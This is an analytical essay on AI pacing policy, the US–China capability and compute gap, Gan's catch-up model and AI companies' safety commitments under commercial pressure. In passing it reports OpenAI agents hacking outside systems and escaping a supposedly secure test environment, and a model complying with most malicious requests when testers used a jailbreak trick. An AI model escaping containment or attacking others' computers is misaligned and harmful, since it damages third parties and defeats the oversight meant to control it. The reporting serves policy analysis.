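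A more basic weakness was that Amodei runs one company, while Beijing needed to know what the United States would do. Even if Chinese officials had been certain that he was sincere, within three days they would also have heard the president and the Speaker of the House put staying ahead of China first, and they would have known that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. A follower in their position had no American slowdown to reciprocate or exploit, so refusing to slow down would have been sensible even in a stag hunt.

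The American government's private view may have been less dismissive than Trump's remarks. Altman said he raised the need for pacing with White House officials in July. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which came after his first essay, recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Officials can worry about AI and still see an advantage in sounding confident before a summit with a rival and an election at home. The incident channel is modest evidence that both governments think a serious accident is possible, but agreeing to it was easy enough that a government might have done so only to have a successful meeting.

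Chinese developers' later actions can't show how they read the essay. They were already advancing quickly before it appeared. Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that found two open-weight models released that summer, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier and cost much less to run. In early December the best open-weight models were still Chinese and still some months behind the best American ones. Chinese laboratories might have made the same progress whether they thought the call was a trick, saw it as an opportunity, or fully believed it but noticed that the Americans were still releasing models.

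## What a one-sided slowdown costs the leader

Dario Amodei's rule was that the democracies could slow down by no more than their lead over China. Applying the rule requires knowing how long the lead is, and estimates published in autumn 2026 ranged from two to nine months.

### How far behind China is

The lowest estimate of the gap, two to three months, came from Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same October article cited Bloomberg Intelligence, which found the best Chinese models about 3% behind the best American ones, down from 9% in May. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave the highest estimate, reporting that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. The research group Epoch AI has the longest record. On its index of general capability, Chinese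 models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. It was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

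A gap of a few percentage points can reflect a large difference in ability. On CAISI's overall scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, which makes its odds about 12 times better. If DeepSeek V4 solves a hard task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. But if DeepSeek V4 solves an easy task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8% of the time, a gap of only about 3 percentage points.

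A lag is also hard to measure in months because new models arrive in jumps. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the result depends on whether an analyst measures from the next frontier model above the follower's level, from the one below it, or between smooth trend lines. Rankings also change quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models. The lag also varies by field. British and American government testers, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks.

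The best single estimate of the lead is probably seven or eight months for difficult work and two or three months for familiar benchmarks. These estimates are based on released models, so they leave out whatever laboratories on either side have kept private.

The American lead in computing power is far larger. In 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* and Astral Codex Ten both put it at about ten to one. The five largest American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, by Epoch AI's count.

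### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper from November, estimates that if the leader stopped completely, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. It would take longer than six months because diffusion, the passage of the leader's methods and knowledge to the follower, slows as the gap closes. The follower then has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely more on its own research.

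In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed *a*, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. The follower's total speed is *a* + δ*G*, and the time it needs to catch a halted leader is

ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ.

Suppose that the follower was keeping pace when the leader stopped, and measure the gap in months of progress at that pace. With *G* at 6, *a* at 0.203 and δ at 0.133, the follower gets about 80% of its initial progress from diffusion and catches up in 12 months:

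| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Follower's speed, compared with the start | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and the rest in the next six. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research also accelerates as it gets more chips and its models help with the work. The initial share from diffusion in that model is 81%.

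Nobody has measured that share. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the simple version, a 12-month catch-up implies a share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

The extra time disappears if Chinese laboratories depend less on American work. In the full model with a six-month lag, the follower catches up in 7.6 months if diffusion supplies only 41% of its progress. Without diffusion, it catches up in six months, or in 4.4 if it also has as much computing power as the leader.

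A leader that slows down without stopping keeps some lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's full model, this takes very little computing power. When both have equally capable models, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. Because quadrupling computing power only doubles speed, the leader can match that pace with under 2% of the computing power it usually uses for research. That is about 0.85% of all its computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. But a leader that slows this much loses almost all of its lead and would have no time to react if the follower surprised it.

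### What the pause buys

Gan sets the pause in a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months. Danger comes both from using a model that is already highly capable and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both dangers at every later level of capability.

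If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If the leader stops capability research for the first 12 months and moves the freed computing power to safety research, the chance falls to 29%. By Gan's formulas, a year of safety research this intensive cuts the danger at each later level to about a tenth. Pausing without that research helps much less. If the leader uses all its computing power to serve customers during the pause, the chance is still 71%.

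The 29% also depends on Gan's main rule that the danger in both countries ends as soon as either completes the transition, for example because the winner intervenes to protect itself. The leader restarts just before the follower catches up, uses its greater computing power to pull ahead again, and finishes first, so the follower's less careful programme never goes through its most dangerous months. If both programmes instead run to completion, a one-sided pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

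The favourable rule is hard to satisfy because the winner would have to neutralise a nuclear power's AI programme. Katzke and Futerman warn that a government that saw this coming would have reason to strike first. So 29% is closer to a best case than a central case.

The leader could improve the worse case by sharing its safety research. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress while the two race to completion, the risk is 94%, the same as for a pause without sharing. If the leader both pauses and shares, the risk falls to 47%. The year of safety research then protects people from the follower's AI as well as the leader's.

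Gan compares other ways for the leader to slow down or take more care while the follower races:

| Leader's policy | Global risk if the first finisher ends the danger | Part of it caused by the follower | Global risk if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 31% | 86% |
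| Full-speed research, with 25% for safety taken from customers | 57% | 16% | 99% |
| Research with older models only | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 47% | 99% |

The last two policies look sensible when the leader is considered alone. A monthly ceiling slows development just enough to keep the danger in any month below a limit. This would lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if it had no rival, but when a follower is racing, the ceiling raises the global risk above that of an outright race.

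The timing explains this, because three-quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the capability scale, which the leader crosses in about three months at full speed. A ceiling has little effect before that stage but prolongs it, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level with less safety knowledge. Making researchers use older models has a similar effect. An early pause causes the same kind of delay while the models are still weak, and the leader then gets through the later stage quickly. This raises a difficulty for company safety frameworks, many of which, like the ceiling, slow development when models become dangerous.

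The percentages are scenario inputs and results calculated from them, not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example. If the transition takes 36 months instead, the leader's best one-sided pause starts almost 15 months in and leaves a 49% risk. In Gan's model, the follower races whatever the leader does. The results therefore show the leader's losses from a pause that the rival ignores or exploits, but not whether the rival would respond that way. Gan's paper treats a pause by both countries as a separate game.

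### The argument from computing power

In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can keep its lead while pacing AI because its real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean capping what laboratories spend on research while they continue to deploy AI. On this view, a lead of a few months in research matters less because a country with more chips can rebuild it.

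A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, so Parrack estimates that the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. It could match the Chinese laboratory with a fraction of its chips, or use twice as much computing power on research as the Chinese laboratory and still have plenty left for safety and security.

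The second part of the argument is that even if the two countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many copies, as workers or as defenders against cyberattacks. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and puts 0.5 into research, while America has 9 and also puts 0.5 into research. America then has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. In practice, several American companies would each have to match the Chinese research effort, but even with four of them the ratio would be 14 to 1.

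Parrack adds that racing is slower than it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this, but it would be hard to show that it would have avoided enough to make up for the slower progress.

Gan's model reveals a gap in the research half of the argument. A leader that only matches the follower's own research isn't overtaken, but diffusion keeps shrinking its lead towards zero. Suppose the leader uses twice as much computing power for research as the follower, which Parrack expects to widen the lead. With the diminishing returns that Gan assumes, the leader would advance about 1.4 times as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the simple version of the model above, the capability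 gap would settle at about a tenth of its original size. Parrack's plan therefore works only if the United States first stops most of the leakage. Parrack accepts much of this, calling the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by distilling models, stealing their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or copying secret methods.

Gan and Parrack also make very different assumptions about Chinese laboratories. Gan assumes the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would support, whereas Parrack's figure of 3.5 to 1 implies about 29%. If Parrack is right, the follower's own research is roughly half as fast as the leader's, and on Gan's figures it would catch a halted leader in about seven months, not 12. The same compute estimates that make pacing look feasible would therefore shorten the time the leader could stop completely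 before being caught.

### How solid is nine to one?

Smuggling is the most direct threat to the ratio. Anthropic's May paper cites an American case against three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, accused of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. That is less than half a per cent of what four American technology companies planned to spend in 2026, but about a seventh of what Alibaba planned to spend a year on average. The paper also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls did not prevent this because they covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. If Chinese companies rented one of America's nine units, the ratio would fall from 9:1 to 4:1.

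Chinese production is a weaker threat for now. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites the Chinese chipmaker SMIC's poor yields and its lack of the most advanced lithography machines, which only one Dutch company makes. Such low output suggests that much of China's existing computing power comes from foreign chips, so the ratio depends heavily on how well Washington enforces its export controls.

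Distillation threatens America's lead in model quality more than its lead in how much AI it can run. It lets a Chinese laboratory skip expensive research, but the laboratory still needs chips to run the resulting model. Parrack's deployment argument would therefore hold even if America lost its entire research lead, as long as Chinese models weren't much cheaper to run. They may be somewhat cheaper. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost up to 53% less than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, and up to 41% more on the other two. Chan describes how Chinese laboratories compress their models by storing numbers less precisely, as American laboratories also do. If a Chinese model needed half the computing power for the same work, America could run only 4.5 times as many AI workers with nine times the chips.

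A national ratio also overstates what the leading laboratories can use, since most AI computing power probably goes elsewhere, as Epoch AI notes. And having more agents may not make up for having worse ones. Nine American agents guarding a network are little help if one better Chinese agent finds a flaw that none of them can detect. Parrack's case is good if the contest is mainly about how widely each country uses AI, but much weaker if a few months' lead in the best model could be decisive, as the people most worried about losing the race believe.

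### Widening the lead first

Anthropic's May paper recommends extending the lead. It argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. American laboratories would then be under less pressure to skip safety tests, and Washington would be better placed to negotiate with Beijing about safety.

The paper gives reasons to worry about a follower that is close behind. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. In CAISI's tests, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This evidence is more about misuse than loss of control, but it somewhat supports Gan's assumption that the follower accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader.

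Gan's figures also support lengthening the lead, at least when the first finisher ends the danger. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter, roughly what chip controls might achieve, would let the leader pause for 13.5 months and lower global risk from 29% to 24%. Halving diffusion through better security would allow a pause of 15.2 months and lower the risk to 18%. A 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time, so these results don't make security the stronger tool. Gan leaves out what such measures would cost and how the follower would respond.

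China's response to controls could cancel their benefit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4. If controls lengthen the lead to 0.3 and enmity stays the same, safety rises to 0.6. But if China takes the controls as proof that America means to dominate it, and enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3. In this example, the controls improve safety only if enmity stays below 0.75. Stafford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way.

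Critics of American policy think enmity has already risen. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that zero-sum thinking, much of it American, has helped lock the United States and China into a struggle to dominate AI. Chinese officials and newspapers treated the controls as hostile, and China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that it will accept worse hardware to escape dependence. Anthropic replies that China began investing heavily in chips years before the controls, and that these investments haven't brought it close to the American level. That early start is good evidence that the controls didn't create China's ambition, but they may still have strengthened it.

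America may also be unable to widen its lead much. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief that America can "lock in" its advantage. In July 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expected the capability gap to widen if current trends held and export controls increasingly hampered China. By the following spring there was little sign of widening, since CAISI's estimate of eight months was close to Epoch AI's average of seven since 2023. Anthropic blames loopholes and distillation. Gan's model supports much the same explanation, because a follower that gets most of its progress from diffusion advances as the leader does, however few chips the follower has. Ahmed's November report may mean that the controls are starting to have more effect, but one forecast of "up to" nine months is weak evidence of a trend.

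Timing is a more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to slow down soon. Amodei feared that dangerous agents could be 6 to 12 months away, but expected the controls to widen America's lead over three to five years. If he was right about both, most of the extra lead would come after the period when he wanted to use it. American laboratories also compete with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic could be two years ahead of China's DeepSeek and still cut corners to beat each other, unless a law or an agreement between them committed them to using that lead for safety work.

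Better security at American laboratories avoids some of these problems. It slows diffusion without taking chips from China, so Beijing has less reason to see it as an attack. Parrack notes that frontier laboratories aren't on course to withstand theft by a foreign state and would probably need government help to do so. A slower pace would give them time to prepare, and a leader that secured its models early in a pause would lose less of its lead.

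## Whether companies keep safety commitments under commercial pressure

Since 2023, American AI companies have promised to hold back models they can't make safe. Most of those promises now depend partly on what other developers do.

### How the promises came to depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first detailed promise in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and set precautions for each level, such as protection against theft. If Anthropic's models became more dangerous before the matching precautions were ready, it would stop training stronger ones until those precautions were in place. The rule applied whatever competitors were doing, except in an extreme emergency. Anthropic's example was a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe that more powerful AI could help prevent.

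Anthropic loosened the rule in October 2024. A footnote to the revised policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

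In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause. The new policy separated the precautions Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry needed, and it relied much more on regular published risk reports. Anthropic still promised to delay, but only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

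Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. A stag-hunt player that doubts its rivals will cooperate would reason the same way. It also makes some sense for the promise to bind only the leader, since Roussel and colleagues find that a leader has more reason to pause than a follower. But the top American companies are so close together that each can usually point to some measure on which it is behind.

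In autumn 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Its 2025 rules would have required it to meet a tougher security standard or hold back once a model crossed this threshold, but the 2026 rules left much more to the company's judgment.

OpenAI wrote the most explicit clause about rivals, which it added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible,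 but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and the last is easy to meet if the rival has no safeguards.

Other companies' frameworks depend on rivals less openly:

| Developer and version | How other developers affect the commitment |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protections |
| Meta, February 2025 | The strictest limits apply to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so an equally dangerous rival model could remove the reason for them |
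| xAI, August 2025 | xAI may release a model with high misuse risk if it expects the benefits, such as help for defenders, to be greater |

The OpenAI and Meta terms rest on the idea that a developer should count only the danger its own model adds. This works fairly well for some kinds of misuse. If a rival's model already tells anyone who asks how to make a weapon, a second model that does the same adds less harm than the first. But these added risks accumulate. Suppose one unsafe model creates a 10% chance of a serious attack in a year, and each additional one adds 2 percentage points. Five more companies could each call their contribution small, but together they would double the risk to 20%.

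The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. A rival's unsafe model doesn't make a company's own model less likely to escape. If each of five models independently had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out lowering safeguards here, if OpenAI applies it strictly.

Leading Chinese developers have published fewer commitments that could depend on what rivals do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 15 other companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy models that exceeded them. By the end of 2025, the evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind, none of them Chinese. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on matters such as testing and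 data security. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory went further in July 2025 by publishing a framework with red lines, but the laboratory doesn't set rules for the companies.

This makes the American clauses easier to trigger. A capable Chinese open-weight model released without comparable safeguards could satisfy the first condition of OpenAI's clause. Anyone who downloads the model can also remove any safeguards it has. A commitment that depends on what the least careful serious competitor does may therefore be weakest when competitors are closest in capability.

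### How well companies kept earlier promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues audited an earlier set of promises, the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration beginning in July 2023. They used a rubric to score each company's public disclosures. The average score was just over half the available points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

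A zero here doesn't prove that a company left its models unprotected, because the audit measured only what companies disclosed, and firms have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. A high score doesn't prove good conduct either, since OpenAI scored highest in the audit even though journalists had reported that it was rushing its safety tests.

In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers sometimes had only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

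Both explanations could be true. An automated test can do in an hour what used to take a person a week, but it mostly finds the problems its designers thought of. One of the *Financial Times*'s sources said that some of GPT-4's most worrying capabilities emerged only after months of examination. Shorter testing is therefore good evidence of haste only if testers also find less, which outsiders usually can't observe.

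Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is a simpler case. Google had promised to publish safety information about significant new models, but it published the first report on this one about three weeks after giving users access to what it called an experimental release. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The delay did Google little harm, and the report did appear, so this was a smaller failure than skipping the tests would have been.

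A later report about OpenAI is more serious. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on 29 September 2026 that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal warnings are common in large companies, and reporters hear mostly about those that proved right, but OpenAI's framework was supposed to bring such concerns to people who could act on them.

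### When companies did hold back

Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude, its chatbot, in the summer of 2022 and didn't release it. The company wanted more time for safety testing and worried about starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March.

OpenAI didn't match Anthropic's restraint and probably couldn't have known about it. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Anthropic's delay gave OpenAI the first big success in the market, as ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months. The delay may not have postponed the race at all. But it didn't ruin Anthropic, which Karpf described in September 2026 as beating OpenAI at its own game.

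On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The government then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

OpenAI had less opportunity to profit from Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal because the same government was restraining both companies. A voluntary pause mainly lacks this shared restraint. But the episode is almost no evidence of Anthropic's own willingness to stop, and Chinese developers weren't under the same orders. The withdrawal also concerned access to models that already existed, so it didn't necessarily slow research on the next ones.

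OpenAI's own pauses came after failures. After the Hugging Face attack that summer, it announced on 18 August a two-week suspension of some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results. OpenAI then improved the security of its tests, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that agents got out of a supposedly secure test environment again in September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

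The two pauses sacrificed real research time, but they were short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between them, and it introduced a new personal assistant and other products at its developers' conference on 29 September, during the second pause. A competitor could reasonably have seen the pauses as repairs, because a company whose experimental models are attacking other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them even if it doesn't care about the long-term risk.

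No competitor announced a matching halt during those 11 days in September. Anthropic announced its next delay two months later, but Amodei gave reasons for it other than OpenAI's pause. It would also be hard to show that anyone gained much from the pause, because a training pause affects products only months later and rivals release new models often. Eleven days may be too short to test how competitors respond to restraint.

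### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies more careful, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top" in his November essay. A company introduces a responsible practice that attracts employees and customers, and its competitors adopt it to avoid losing them.

His main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few do so, he says, other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice. If care about safety attracts good engineers, then *k*, the speed a company gives up for each unit of safety, becomes smaller.

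The spread of safety frameworks fits his account. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also asking for such policies, and OpenAI had started work on its own before Anthropic's policy could have had much influence. The rival-dependent terms spread along with the frameworks. Employees and customers can reward a company for publishing a policy much more easily than for quietly deciding not to train a model.

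Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over the others, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, makes this the main objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). If Anthropic races to superintelligence to set an example, its competitors may copy the racing too. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards far too low to make this worthwhile. He adds that Amodei says a company can influence others without being first, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

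The essay also proposes a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks of their frontier models.
- Testing and auditing would check those assessments.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.
- The government would pace the frontier as a whole.

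Amodei wants states to remain free to impose stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from being sued. These positions would leave Anthropic more exposed to state rules and lawsuits, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that he is asking for regulation to protect the company.

### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic postponed pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest, without waiting for the law to require it. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its progress on security and alignment was still unsatisfactory. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

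According to Constantin, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leaders. It also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

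Moving the senior staff is probably the strongest evidence of sincerity, because losing them would badly hurt a company trying to race in secret. A large number of repaired security flaws is harder to interpret, since it could mean unusual diligence, unusually poor security beforehand, or both.

Anthropic's most original step is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at improving future models. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. He says the wait may get longer.

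A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because Anthropic's researchers can go on using the previous model. If a new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days loses *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days of work at the new speed:

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days lost | 5.5 days lost | 8.2 days lost |
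| 25% | 2.8 days lost | 12 days lost | 18 days lost |
| 100% | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |

The rule therefore does little to slow research unless each new model is a large improvement on the last. Its effect grows as self-improvement accelerates, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown. The rule is more useful for inspection, since evaluators get the full 14 days to study a model before it starts helping to build its successor.

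The six-week delay is larger but still small compared with the recent acceleration. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. Even if the company stopped all its research, not just one training run, for six weeks of a year and worked at the doubled speed for the rest, it would make 77% more progress than in a full year at the old speed. It would be moving more slowly than it could, but its rivals would still see it moving faster than before.

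Competitors' first responses were mixed. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay on the same day. They proposed evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence can become and shared standards for more powerful models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Supporting common rules is different from matching Anthropic's delay. One day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement with a leap in its Gemini models. On 5 December, five days after Anthropic announced its delay, it was too early to tell whether these companies would slow down.

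After the announcement, Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, at $98.85. The offer price was $83. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because other news could have moved the price, but it counts against the claim that a public company can't announce even a short delay without alarming its shareholders.

### The case against Anthropic

The most prominent criticism came on 18 November, just before the shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public.

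Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. They agreed that Anthropic was dangerous but not on how fast to build AI, so the list is much better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of support for a slowdown.

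Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral promise to pause, presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The first charge is true, though "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published the February revision and Kaplan explained it to a magazine. The second describes a real conflict, but a company selling shares must by law tell investors about both its prospects and its risks. Anthropic's leaked prospectus is an extreme example. Basu relates that it laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Judging the third charge requires a closer look at each bill, since a company can oppose one clause for good reasons and another out of self-interest.

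The statement's claim that Anthropic isn't a safe AI company could be true even if Anthropic is safer than the others. The Future of Life Institute, whose chair Max Tegmark signed the statement, gave Anthropic the joint highest grade, a C+, in a December 2025 comparison of eight AI companies. Buyers and recruits who compare companies will reward Anthropic for its top grade, but the danger to everyone depends on whether safety practices that earn a C+ are adequate.

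Selling shares could make this conflict worse. In September, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the market strongly discouraged slowing down, even for executives who sincerely wanted to. Martin added that investment in AI might reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a slowdown by these firms could affect the whole economy. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to consider its mission as well as profit, but the law doesn't require them to slow down.

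Karpf thought Amodei's concern was sincere but came second to his commercial ambitions, because he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. OpenAI postponed its listing, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The delay was a smaller sacrifice if OpenAI could raise the money privately.

Anthropic gave critics more evidence when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay. Pacing permits progress, so the releases were consistent with it, but they help explain why people who had heard earlier warnings took the new ones less seriously. In June, Anthropic had proposed a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI if the leading laboratories took part and could prove they had slowed down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving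 itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think this was a genuine call, and said Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. He later signed the November statement.

Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. This matters because the race to the top depends on safety-minded people choosing Anthropic over its competitors. If they stop believing that Anthropic is different, the reward for being careful shrinks.

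### Evaluators inside the company

In a September essay, Amodei promised to give outsiders ongoing access to Anthropic, and in October METR agreed to assess the company's models and safety practices. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government puts them there and can impose large fines. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

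He also doubts that evaluators working beside Anthropic's employees can remain independent. If they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply for jobs there, but if Anthropic pays them the same, they will depend on its money. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned large fees from the energy company Enron and failed to expose its fraud.

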